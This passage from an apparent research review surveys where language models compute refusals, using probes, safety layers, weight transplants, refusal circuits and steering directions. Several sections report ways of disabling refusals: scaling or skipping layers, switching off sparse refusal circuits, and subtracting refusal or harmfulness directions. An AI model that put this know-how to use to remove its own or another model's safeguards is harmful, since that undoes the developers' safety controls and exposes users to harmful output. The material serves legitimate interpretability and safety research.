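Zhou and colleagues labelled the prompts by kind rather than by how the model responded, so any link to refusal is indirect. They also found that the classifiers worked about as well on base models, which have had no safety training, so alignment can't have created the early separation. They conclude that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining and that alignment connects these concepts to refusals in later layers.

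They looked for that connection by applying the output head to later layers. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the top predictions for harmless prompts became welcoming words at around layers 16 to 24. In the aligned models, harmful prompts led to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" in the middle layers, and the last layers turned these into the opening of an answer. Base models showed no such pattern. The words may appear at layer 16 only because that is the first layer from which the output head can decode them. Among seven chat models, those with more uniform predictions across harmful prompts tended to comply with fewer of them (a correlation of −0.52), but this could easily be chance with so few models.

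One of their results does suggest that alignment changes the early layers. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map with similar points close together, and gave it no labels. In most of the aligned models, harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups after eight or nine layers, but in the base models they didn't separate well. A linear classifier can find the difference in both kinds of model, but in the aligned ones it seems to become a much more prominent feature of the hidden state about a quarter of the way through a 32-layer network. That is close to where Noirot Ferrand and colleagues found good agreement.

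A control experiment in the appendix is harder to reconcile with the idea of a dedicated classifier. Zhou and colleagues tested whether their weak classifiers were simply memorising the data. They first gave harmless prompts random labels. Accuracy mostly stayed near 50%, but it averaged up to 67% for Llama 3 and the Mistral models, and they only guess at why. They then used the classifiers to distinguish harmless prompts written by GPT-4 from harmless prompts written by Claude 3 Opus. The topics were very similar, and people would find the two sets hard to tell apart, but the classifiers' accuracy, averaged over the layers, was about 94% to 97%.

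Early hidden states evidently make many properties of a prompt available to a linear classifier, including some that the model has no obvious use for. The classifiers' success in telling GPT-4's prompts from Claude's therefore doesn't show that Llama 2 contains a module for that task. The classifiers may have relied on prompt length (GPT-4's prompts averaged 9.8 tokens and Claude's 13.9) or on some other trace of style. The experiment also casts doubt on the main result. The harmful prompts came from published datasets and the harmless ones from GPT-4 and Claude, so some of the 95% accuracy may reflect who wrote the prompts.

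Later work has reduced this problem. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) rewrote prompts to even out differences in style, then tested three newer models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Well before the final layer, linear probes could still identify prompts of the kind models are meant to refuse. Their labels also describe the prompts rather than the models' answers.

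### The separation peaks and then falls

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues have a second piece of evidence, which doesn't depend on a trained head. They measured how far apart refused and answered prompts lie at each layer with the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well data fall into groups. For a prompt $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other prompts in its own class and $b_i$ its average distance to those in the other class. Its score is

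$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

and the score for a layer is the average over all prompts. It is close to 1 if the classes form tight, distant clusters, about 0 if they overlap completely, and negative if prompts tend to lie closer to the other class than to their own.

The score peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell. If refusal emerged gradually across all the layers, one would expect the two classes to keep moving apart until the end. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues explain the fall by proposing that the classifier finishes before the last layer and that later layers add information irrelevant to the classification.

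For example, suppose the two classes differ by 2 units along one axis, and all other differences between prompts put any two of them 1 unit apart. Then $a = 1$ and $b = \sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$, so the silhouette score is 0.55. If later layers increase the other differences to 10 units but keep the class difference at 2 units, then $a = 10$ and $b \approx 10.2$, and the score drops to 0.02. A linear head could still separate the classes perfectly using only the axis along which they differ.

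The score peaks at the layer where the difference between refused and answered prompts is largest relative to everything else in the hidden state. Information about refusal can remain fully available after that layer, and later layers may still use or revise it. The falling score is therefore compatible with the early-classifier view, but it is weak evidence that the decision is complete by the peak.

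Refusals don't always follow this pattern. In Kazei's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for refusals over unknown facts kept improving through the network and was most accurate at the last of the 28 layers. An unsupervised map showed the same trend, with the classes heavily mixed at layer 14 and the refusals in their own cluster by layer 28. The sample is narrow, since the model is small and all 147 of its refusals concerned events after its training data ended, but the result is evidence against a single early classifier for every kind of refusal. A dangerous request can often be recognized from its wording, while a model may have to try to retrieve a fact before it can detect that the fact is missing.

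### Where the classifier would begin and end

Even if the hypothesis is right, cutting the network at different depths can show where the classifier ends but not where it begins. Suppose it occupies layers 4 to 6. A network cut after layer 5 contains only part of it and predicts refusals imperfectly. A network cut after layer 6 contains all of it, so the predictions stop improving at that depth.

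Truncation can't locate the start of the classifier because every truncated network begins at layer 1. Layers 1 to 3 might belong to the classifier, or they might only combine word fragments into the words and phrases that every later computation needs. The curve would look the same either way. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Removing the first layers as well wouldn't solve the problem, since layer 4 can only work on the kind of input that layer 3 produces.

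Where the classifier ends is also less certain than the curve suggests, because the trained head can complete a computation that the model itself completes later. For example, if one direction in the hidden state at layer 6 encodes that a prompt mentions a weapon and another encodes that it asks for instructions, a linear head can add the two and predict a refusal, even if the model doesn't combine them until layer 15. The head can also make the classifier seem to end too late, because the verdict may already exist at layer 4 in a form that no linear head can extract.

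A more direct test is to change a hidden state partway through the full network and observe the answer. Zhou and colleagues did this at about 70% of the depth. Llama-3-8B's rate of compliance with harmful prompts rose from 0.2% to 23.6%, so for many of those prompts, refusal still depended on the hidden state at that point, well after the early layers had separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Llama-2-7b, the same change raised the rate only from 0% to 1.7%. They changed only the last token's state, so the remaining layers could still draw on the rest of the prompt through attention.

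## The view that refusal is concentrated in the middle layers

A trained head may rely on information that the model never uses. Experiments on a model's weights avoid this problem. The experimenter changes or replaces the weights of a few layers, runs the whole network and counts the refusals. Several of these experiments suggest that refusal depends on layers somewhat deeper than the first fifth of the network.

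Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* that a small set of adjacent layers in the middle of a chat model is crucial for telling malicious prompts from normal ones. They call these the safety layers.

### Locating the safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues examined chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and Phi-3 mini. They first compared pairs of prompts by the cosine similarity of their hidden states $u$ and $v$ at the last token:

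$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At each layer, the experimenters averaged the similarity over pairs of normal prompts, and again over pairs of one normal and one malicious prompt. The two averages should be about the same as long as the network handles both kinds of prompt alike. A clear gap opened in the middle layers. For example, averages of 0.95 for normal pairs and 0.90 for mixed pairs would mean typical angles of 18 and 26 degrees, a gap of 8 degrees.

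The pretrained versions of these models showed no such gap, except for Phi-3, whose pretrained version isn't public, so Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that alignment creates the safety layers. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest the weaker conclusion that alignment enlarges a distinction pretraining has already produced, and that this distinction is detectable by cosine similarity only once it is large.

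The gap locates the band only roughly. To find its edges, the experimenters multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a factor greater than 1 and counted how many harmless prompts the model then refused. They extended the range one layer at a time, counting the new layer as a safety layer if these refusals increased and leaving it out if they fell, because they reasoned that amplifying an unrelated layer dilutes the effect of the others. Multiplying the weights by a factor below 1 made the models less safe.

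Over-refusal is a sensitive measure because chat models already refuse most openly harmful prompts, which leaves little room for an increase, whereas they may either refuse or answer a harmless question such as "How to kill the process?" In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three models to separate malicious prompts from ordinary harmless ones, then applied them to 100 harmless prompts of the kind that models over-refuse. The probes classified these much as they classified malicious prompts. This is a further reason to measure over-refusal, since whatever strengthens a model's response to harm should affect these prompts too. However, such prompts often provoke a refusal through a single word like "kill", so the search may find the layers that respond to alarming words,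 which could be only one part of the decision to refuse.

Baek's seminar slides on the paper, also titled *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, list the final bands. The last column gives the first and last layer numbers divided by the total number of layers.

| Model | Layers in the model | Safety layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 6 to 12 | 19% to 38% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 6 to 14 | 19% to 44% |
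| Gemma 2B | 18 | 6 to 11 | 33% to 61% |
| Phi-3 mini | 32 | 11 to 15 | 34% to 47% |

Only Gemma's band extends past the halfway point. The search adjusts the two ends of a single range, so each band would be continuous even if the relevant layers were scattered.

Li, Yao and colleagues also tested the bands during fine-tuning, which can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. When they froze the safety layers and let the other layers change, the models gave far fewer harmful answers than after full fine-tuning and did about as well on the new task. This held for ordinary data and for three kinds of harmful or manipulated data. The frozen layers evidently preserve much of the refusal behaviour even when the layers before and after them change. But freezing any part of a model limits how far fine-tuning can alter it, which may account for some of the benefit. As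 Baek points out, the evidence also comes from only a few models and a private dataset of 721 items.

### Copying weights into a twin model

If a few layers hold most of a model's refusal behaviour, copying their weights into a model that lacks it should make that model refuse. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested this on two pairs of models in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. The models in each pair share an architecture, but only one has had the safety training under study. The researchers copied selected weights from that model into the other and counted the refusals.

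The first pair is RealSafe-R1-7B, which received safety training on about 15,000 examples, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each has 28 layers. The second pair is the safety-trained Llama model saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 32 layers each.

Zong and colleagues took harmful prompts from three datasets, TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, and kept 30 from each that the safety-trained model had refused and its twin had answered. The number of these prompts that a hybrid refuses therefore measures how many of the missing refusals it has acquired. The researchers checked every answer by hand.

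The table gives the number of refusals out of 30 on TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, in that order.

| Weights copied | RealSafe pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All feed-forward weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| First five layers | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8, 2, 11 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First half | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
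| Second half | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |

In all six comparisons, the feed-forward weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights. Zong and colleagues repeated the test on the RealSafe pair with 100 new harmful prompts, chosen the same way. The feed-forward weights produced 61 refusals and the attention weights 8.

That difference is too large to be chance, but the feed-forward transplant is also larger. Based on the two architectures' dimensions, the feed-forward parts have about seven times as many weights as the attention parts in the Qwen-based pair and about four times as many in the Llama pair. Feed-forward weights may transfer more refusals partly because there are more of them.

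Copying the weights also transferred over-refusal. Zong and colleagues collected 100 harmless prompts that RealSafe had refused and its twin had answered. The hybrid with all of RealSafe's feed-forward weights refused 33 of them. The hybrids with its attention weights, five of its layers or half its network each refused at most 7. The feed-forward hybrid also refused 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt questions. The Llama hybrid refused none of its harmless TwinPrompt questions, but there were only five.

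### The block from layer 8 to layer 11

Next, Zong and colleagues divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers and copied one block at a time. They number layers from 0, so layers 8 to 11 are the ninth to twelfth. The RealSafe pair gave these refusals out of 30:

| Layers copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 to 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 8 to 11 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
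| 12 to 15 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 16 to 19 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 to 23 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 24 to 27 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

In the Llama pair, single blocks produced almost no refusals. Layers 8 to 11 produced two on TwinPrompt, none on SGXSTest and one on AdvBench. All the other blocks together produced one.

A greedy search uses these results. It starts from the twin and repeatedly adds whichever remaining block increases refusals the most. If blocks tie, it takes the one that yields more safe answers that aren't explicit refusals. Zong and colleagues ran the search for both pairs on all three datasets, and it picked layers 8 to 11 first every time.

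The block ranked first in all six searches, but the margins were tiny. It led the runner-up by one refusal in four searches and tied on refusals in the other two. In one of those ties, the Llama pair's SGXSTest search, all eight blocks had zero refusals.

One of the paper's results suggests how much these counts vary by chance. Zong and colleagues also tested over-refusal on 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, following the search orders from the three datasets. Once all seven blocks are in place, the three hybrids are the same model. Yet in the RealSafe pair they refused 3, 3 and 6 of the prompts, probably because their answers were randomly sampled at a temperature of 0.6. A lead of one refusal is well within that variation.

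The larger test gives slightly more support to layers 8 to 11. With 100 harmful prompts, they again came first with 13 refusals, ahead of layers 20 to 23 with 11 and layers 4 to 7 with 8. The other blocks had between 4 and 7. Random variation may also account for a good part of these totals. The twin had answered each prompt once, but it would probably refuse a few on a second try even without a transplant. Separate transplants of the first five layers, the middle five, the last five and all the attention weights each produced exactly 8 refusals, as expected if none of them did much. Checking this would require rerunning the unmodified twin on the same prompts. If it refused about 8, layers 8 to 11 would have added only about five refusals.

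Zong and colleagues also split the block into single layers in the RealSafe pair. Layer 8 alone produced 3, 5 and 6 refusals on the three datasets, compared with 7, 3 and 10 for the whole block. Adding layer 9 to layer 8 lowered the counts to 2, 3 and 2. With so few refusals, these results are only weak evidence for how the individual layers rank.

Layers 8 to 11 came first in two architectures and on a fourth set of prompts, and they fall within the band that Li, Yao and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B by a different method. This consistency still suggests that these layers matter slightly more than other blocks of the same size, though no block of four layers appears to account for much of the refusal behaviour by itself.

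### Refusals that need many layers together

Zong and colleagues copied the attention and feed-forward weights of the five middle layers in the Llama pair, which produced no refusals on the 90 prompts. The exact centre of a 32-layer network lies around layers 13 to 18, so this transplant probably missed layers 8 to 11. The result still counts against a broad claim that refusal is concentrated in the middle layers.

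The same pair of models shows how much the layers depend on one another. On TwinPrompt, copying the eight feed-forward blocks one at a time produced 3 refusals, while copying them together produced 21. On AdvBench, the figures were 1 and 17. Most of the refusals therefore came from combinations of blocks. The choice of models may partly explain this. The safety-trained model started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. If its twin is the plain pretrained version, the two also differ in how they handle instructions generally, and a small transplant would have to make up for that difference as well.

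The first half of the layers did not always beat the second. In the Llama pair, it clearly did on two of the three datasets. In the RealSafe pair, the second half did better on the 100-prompt test, with 44 refusals to 24, even though the first half contains layers 8 to 11. In all four greedy searches on that pair, including the one on the larger set, the second block chosen was deeper than the first and came from layers 16 to 23. The best combinations for RealSafe therefore spanned much of the network's depth.

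Adding a block sometimes reduced refusals, as happened in five of the six searches on the small datasets. For RealSafe on TwinPrompt, the count rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 with all seven. On the larger set, it rose from 13 to 64, then fell to 61. A drop of three could be chance, and we should expect some decline at the end when a search keeps choosing the highest of several noisy counts. But the effect of a block seems to depend on which others are present. In the Llama pair, the greedy search added layers 20 to 23 last on both TwinPrompt and AdvBench, where they raised refusals from 12 to 21 and from 12 to 17. On SGXSTest, adding the same layers coincided with a fall from 8 to 4.

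A layer's effect on refusal depends on the other layers present, so it is hard to give any layer a fixed share of the behaviour. A safety-trained layer placed in the twin model without safety training receives inputs it did not receive in training. A block of layers that has no effect alone may still be essential once the safety-trained blocks before it are in place.

### Refusal circuits and redundancy

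The parts of a model that produce refusals may also be much smaller than a layer. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for refusal circuits, which they define as sparse sets of components that can produce refusals by themselves. They searched among individual units in the feed-forward parts of every layer. They studied an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, as well as Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B before any safety training, when those two models already refuse some harmful prompts.

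The circuits Yu and colleagues found contain less than 1% of each model's parameters. Disabling the circuit reduced the share of 159 harmful prompts that the models refused from 55% to zero in Llama, from 61% to 0.63% (one prompt) in Qwen, and from 36% to 0.63% in Mistral. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen units in each weight matrix, and the models refused 38% of the prompts in Llama, 23% in Qwen and 42% in Mistral. The random units were distributed across the layers in the same way as the circuit, so depth alone can't explain the difference. The particular units matter, although disabling random units in Qwen also removed more than half of its refusals.

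When the experimenters instead disabled all the feed-forward units outside the circuits, the circuits refused every harmful prompt in a separate test. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a circuit that refuses everything would also pass. The search looked for units that produce refusals when given harmful prompts and never required the circuits to answer harmless ones.

Yu and colleagues report how many units each circuit has but not which layers the units come from. The search covered every layer and kept all the attention weights active, so although the circuits are very sparse, they may extend through the whole network.

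The circuits are also not unique. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on the same model, the circuits overlapped by an average of only 26%, measured as the number of shared units divided by the number of units in either circuit. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 41% of their units. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence of redundancy, meaning that several sets of units can each produce refusals. Some of the difference may instead come from the search, if it picks up units that contribute little.

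Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence of redundancy. They restricted safety training to the units of the circuit and compared the result with training an equal number of randomly chosen units. Before this training, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to about 50% of the test prompts. Training only the circuit reduced this to about 5%, and training only the random units reduced it to about 20%. Training the circuit worked better, but the random units also learned a large part of the behaviour. Where refusal ends up in a model may therefore depend partly on which weights its developers trained. A 2026 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B also found redundancy across whole layers, since no single layer was necessary for refusal, not even the one with the strongest effect.

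### How deep the middle is

This view is closer to the early-classifier view than the word "middle" suggests. Layers 8 to 11 end 43% of the way through the RealSafe pair's network and 38% of the way through the Llama pair's. The safety layers of Llama 2 and Llama 3 begin at 19%, almost exactly where the truncated classifiers of Noirot Ferrand and colleagues began to predict refusals fairly well. A classification head that reads layer 6 may be using the first results of a computation that continues to layer 12. If so, accuracy should keep improving as the head is moved from layer 6 to layer 12, and an F1 score of just above 0.8 at a fifth of the depth leaves room for that improvement.

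The two kinds of experiment also measure different things. Zong and colleagues note that transplants show where a model stores safety-relevant information, not how it computes a refusal. A transplant can only detect layers where safety training made a relevant difference. Suppose both twins recognise a dangerous request at layer 5, but only the safety-trained twin has learned to refuse it, at layer 10. Copying layer 5 into the other twin would change nothing, even though every refusal depends on that layer. Copying layer 10 might produce refusals, because the other twin's own layer 5 already supplies the input layer 10 needs.

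## The view that harm is recognised early and refusal is settled later

On the third view, layers in the first half of the network represent that a request is harmful, and later layers determine whether the model refuses. If so, a classifier that reads layer 6 can correctly identify a harmful request and still mispredict whether the model will refuse it. There is a similar gap between models, since two models may recognise the same dangerous request although only one has learned to refuse it.

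This view relies on distinguishing information that is readable in a hidden state from information that controls the answer. Harm is readable at a layer if a simple rule can separate harmful from harmless prompts using the hidden states there. The information about harm controls the answer if changing it alone changes whether the model refuses. Information can be readable without controlling the answer, as when Zhou and colleagues' classifiers could tell prompts written by GPT-4 from those written by Claude, though authorship presumably had no effect on the refusals.

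Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so most prompts can't separate harm from refusal. The informative prompts are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these exceptions to compare the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt. The latter belongs to the chat template, a fixed set of markers showing where the user's turn ends and the answer begins. Attention gives both tokens access to the complete instruction. The template seems to matter for refusal, since the team's blog post of the same title reports that models refused far fewer harmful instructions without the template's closing markers.

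At each position, the team located two groups of hidden states, one for harmful prompts that the model refused and one for harmless prompts that it answered. They then checked which group the exceptions (harmful prompts that it answered and harmless prompts that it refused) were closer to.

| Prompt | Closer group at the last instruction token | Closer group at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
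| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful prompts | Answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless prompts | Refused harmful prompts |

The hidden states therefore group by harm at the end of the instruction and by the model's behaviour at the end of the prompt. Of the neighbouring tokens the team tested, only the last instruction token showed the grouping by harm.

This result gives an order of positions in the text, which is weak evidence about the order of layers. Every token passes through every layer, so the result doesn't show that harm appears at, say, layer 10 and refusal at layer 20. It implies an order in depth only if the last token gets its information about harm from the end of the instruction. Attention in layer 12, for example, can use only what the earlier token held after layer 11. In that case, refusal would have to form at least one layer after the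 representation of harm it draws on, but the two-stage view needs a much larger gap.

### Asking the model about harm

Grouping shows only that harm and refusal can be read from the hidden states. To test whether they control the answer, Zhao and colleagues computed two directions in those states. The harmfulness direction is the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the average difference between refused and accepted prompts. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity of the two is only about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees. Adding either direction to the hidden states of a harmless prompt can make the model refuse it, so counting refusals can't show that the two directions have different roles.

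The team's main test therefore asks the model about a request instead of having it respond to the request. The prompt states what a user wants, such as to make a cake, and the model must answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For the cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No". For a harmful request, the model normally answers "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". The harmfulness direction apparently changes the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction makes negative words more likely whatever the assessment.

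A reader of the blog post objected that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of "No" answers, and a model that answers "No" to a question hasn't declined to answer it. The team replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting words associated with refusal. If so, the layers where the direction appears could be evidence of where the model chooses its words rather than where it decides to refuse.

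The test has also had mixed results on newer models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies. In Llama 3.1 8B it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter rerun that matched the size of the change and included a random direction for comparison. The two directions do seem distinct in other models as well, with a cosine of 0.16 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. *HARC* (2026) starts from this separation and fine-tunes models so that the two directions move together.

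### Skipping one later layer

Li and Harris tested more directly whether Llama 3 8B detects harm in earlier layers and settles refusal in later ones. They trained a separate linear probe for harmfulness at each layer, using the last prompt token. At layer 16, halfway through the network, the probe's AUC was 0.946. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts had a positive danger reading at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer.

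For at least 31% of these prompts, then, the model did not refuse even though a probe could detect the harm. The share may be lower for the ordinary model, because some of these tests used a version that skips layers, and such versions give more harmful answers. As with any probe, the model may also not have used the signal that the probe detected.

Li and Harris then changed a single later layer while the model processed the prompt. Skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer for six combinations of prompt and layer. Running a layer that the model would otherwise have skipped turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals stayed refusals. Li and Harris counted a reversal only if two automatic judges agreed.

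In one of the seven cases, the request was for a fake news report about a government disaster. The probe at layer 16 strongly indicated harm. The model refused with layer 21 in place but wrote the report without it. In the case that went the other way, the model agreed to write an exposé based on unverified claims until the experimenters restored layer 20.

Six reversals among 176 refusals (3.4%) are enough to refute the claim that the model always refuses when harm is readable at layer 16, but they don't show that layers 20 and 21 usually determine whether it refuses. For most of the prompts tested, no single change mattered. Both published examples are fairly mild requests, and the model may have been so close to answering them that almost any disturbance would have made it answer. Changing the hidden state at random by the same amount and counting the reversed refusals would show whether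 the skipped layers have a special role.

The later layers may still matter for the 170 refusals that didn't change. If these layers are redundant, a refusal would disappear only when several of them are removed together.

A further example suggests that the hidden state at layer 16 does influence refusal. Li and Harris took a harmless request for a tutorial on finding and repairing login vulnerabilities, and a matching harmful request for one on exploiting them. They copied the last token's state at layer 16 from the harmful run into the harmless one. The model then began "I am not capable of providing tutorials" but went on to outline how developers can repair the flaws. A random state of the same size did not produce the refusal-like opening. In this one pair, information from the middle of the network was enough to start a refusal but not to sustain it.

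### When refusal words become the leading prediction

If later layers turn recognition into refusal, we might expect refusal words to emerge there. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, looked for them in the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B with the logit lens. The model refused all 17 harmful prompts they used, opening each answer with "I'm sorry, but I". The table shows how often the lens ranked the actual next word first at two points in the answer. The second column of counts is for the word that starts the refusal itself, such as "cannot".

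| Layer | "sorry" | Start of the refusal proper |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| 22 | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Last | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

By layer 23, "sorry" led in all 17 cases. The change from none to all happened within five layers, roughly four fifths of the way through the network.

Howard and colleagues warn that this shows when particular words become the leading prediction and doesn't identify a causal decision point. "Sorry" is the third token of the answer, so the model predicts it after "I'm" is already in the text, and any decision made while the model processed the prompt came earlier. Lombardo and colleagues found that the output head works poorly before the last fifth of the layers even on ordinary text, so "sorry" may become the leading prediction at layer 22 only because the head starts to work there. Applying the lens to the openings of helpful answers would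 help to check this. If "Sure" also became the leading prediction around layer 22, the timing would have little to do with refusal.

The same study has evidence that the refusal is settled before the model starts writing. In seven models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, a linear classifier on the last prompt token, which comes before any of the model's output, predicted refusals with an AUC between 0.992 and 0.996. These classifiers were trained on the models' actual refusals, not on labels of harm.

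The verdict may not be readable in an early layer. Howard and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one that worked best, which was layer 22 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen2.5, that is about as deep as the layer where "sorry" takes the lead. Earlier layers may have worked nearly as well, since a layer needed only a tiny advantage to be chosen.

Recognition of harm, by contrast, starts in the earliest layers. Howard and colleagues also trained a classifier to sort harmful prompts into ten kinds, including violence, harassment and privacy violations. In Qwen2.5 7B its average AUC was 0.903 at the first layer and only slightly higher, 0.937, at layer 22, which did best on validation data. With shuffled labels it was 0.497, about chance. Much of the early performance probably comes from individual words, since prompts about guns, for example, tend to contain the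 word "gun".

### Differences between model families

The layer at which refusal becomes fixed may depend on the model. Reblitz-Richardson compared models using matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. The experiment runs each model on both requests, copies information from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and measures how far this moves the model's state along the refusal direction. If removing the harmful content at some layer no longer reduces the refusal signal, the refusal must already be fixed by that layer.

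In Llama 3.1 8B, removing harmful content had a consistent effect from layer 8 to layer 14. At layer 16 the effect was −0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.084 to 0.052, so it may have been zero. Adding harmful content to a harmless request at layer 16 still increased the refusal signal by 0.142. A refusal is therefore hard to undo by layer 16, but the model can still switch from answering to refusing.

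Reblitz-Richardson summarises this imbalance as

$$A = \frac{|E| - |D|}{|E| + |D|},$$

where $E$ is the effect of adding harmful content and $D$ the effect of removing it. A value near 1 means that only adding has an effect, and a negative value means that removing has the larger one. For Llama at layer 16, $A$ is (0.142 − 0.014)/(0.142 + 0.014) = 0.82.

OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, behaved differently from Llama. Removing harmful content at layer 16 still clearly reduced its refusal signal, so it commits at that layer or later. At layer 12, $A$ was −0.28 for Llama and −0.54 for OLMo, but Llama's value was too uncertain to separate the two models. Qwen2.5 7B responded to changes in both directions at the layer tested. In gpt-oss-20b, which writes out its reasoning before answering, the content of the reasoning turned seven of seven harmless requests into refusals,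 and six of ten refusals of harmful requests into compliance. Such a model cannot make its final commitment at any layer of the first pass.

This is weak evidence for a difference between model families. The Llama result comes from 36 pairs of requests, and the models also differ in training, vocabulary and, in one case, size. For Llama and OLMo, the experiment measured movement along an internal direction, which does not necessarily change the model's answer. In a test that graded requests by the severity of the user's intent, OLMo refused only about 17% of the most harmful ones, so there was little refusal behaviour to compare with the internal signal. It refused 62% of a separate set of 100 harmful requests.

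### What refusal uses

Reblitz-Richardson's study also shows that a model can hold relevant knowledge that has little effect on refusal. Using moral judgement as the comparison, the study identified directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text, copied only the top few between paired runs of OLMo, and compared the effect with that of copying everything. A value of 0.66 means that the selected directions reproduced 66% of the full effect.

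| Directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Moral judgement depended on more of the set as it grew, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter, close to the 0.33 from a single harm direction. OLMo's refusals thus seem to depend on a fairly narrow signal of harm and to be unaffected by much of what the model represents about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested refusal on 42 pairs, and the one confidence interval reported for the gap between the two effects runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero, so the gap is uncertain.

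Llama again differed. At layer 12, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so recognition and refusal may be more closely connected in some models than in others.

The moral directions and the refusal direction also form at different stages of training, at least in OLMo, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. The moral directions had almost fully formed by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them by about 40 degrees. The pretrained model had only a weak precursor of the refusal direction, with a cosine of 0.155 to its final form. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts. It also makes a two-stage arrangement plausible, since safety training would have added refusal to a network that could already recognise harm.

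### From content to wording in Gemma

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, examined the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for the features that were most active on harmful prompts compared with ordinary ones. At layer 9 these mostly concerned procedures, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while at layer 31 they concerned refusal language, including apologies and safety warnings.

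The choice of prompts may explain the first half of this apparent progression from recognising content to producing a refusal. The harmful prompts mostly asked for instructions, while the ordinary ones asked for facts, such as the speed of light. A feature for step-by-step guides could separate the two sets without representing harm.

Switching off the 250 most relevant features at each layer is more informative. An automatic judge sorted the answers to 20 harmful prompts into formal refusals, deflections that avoid the request without clearly declining it, and answers that do neither.

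| Layer changed | Formal refusals | Deflections | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| 31 | 15 | 3 | 2 |

The features at layer 9 were hardly needed for refusal, but those at layers 20 and 31 were needed for some of it. Changing the features at layer 31 also shifted the answers from "I cannot" towards impersonal warnings that a request is dangerous. The study used only 20 prompts and three of the 42 layers, so it can't show where between layers 9 and 20 the features begin to matter. The information at layer 9 might also be spread over more than 250 features.

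Khindkar and Povarova also changed the wording of refusals while mostly leaving the refusals in place. Gemma already declined to answer questions about its hidden instructions. When they added the average difference between harmful and ordinary prompts at layer 20, words and phrases about danger and illegality in its responses rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for a random direction. The model still refused more than 80% of the time. This suggests that the reason the model will give for a refusal can still be changed at layer 20, just under halfway through its layers.

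### A shared commitment with different reasons

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar sequence, "commit-then-specify", in which a model first commits to refusing and then, in its last layers, specifies whether the reason is safety or missing knowledge.

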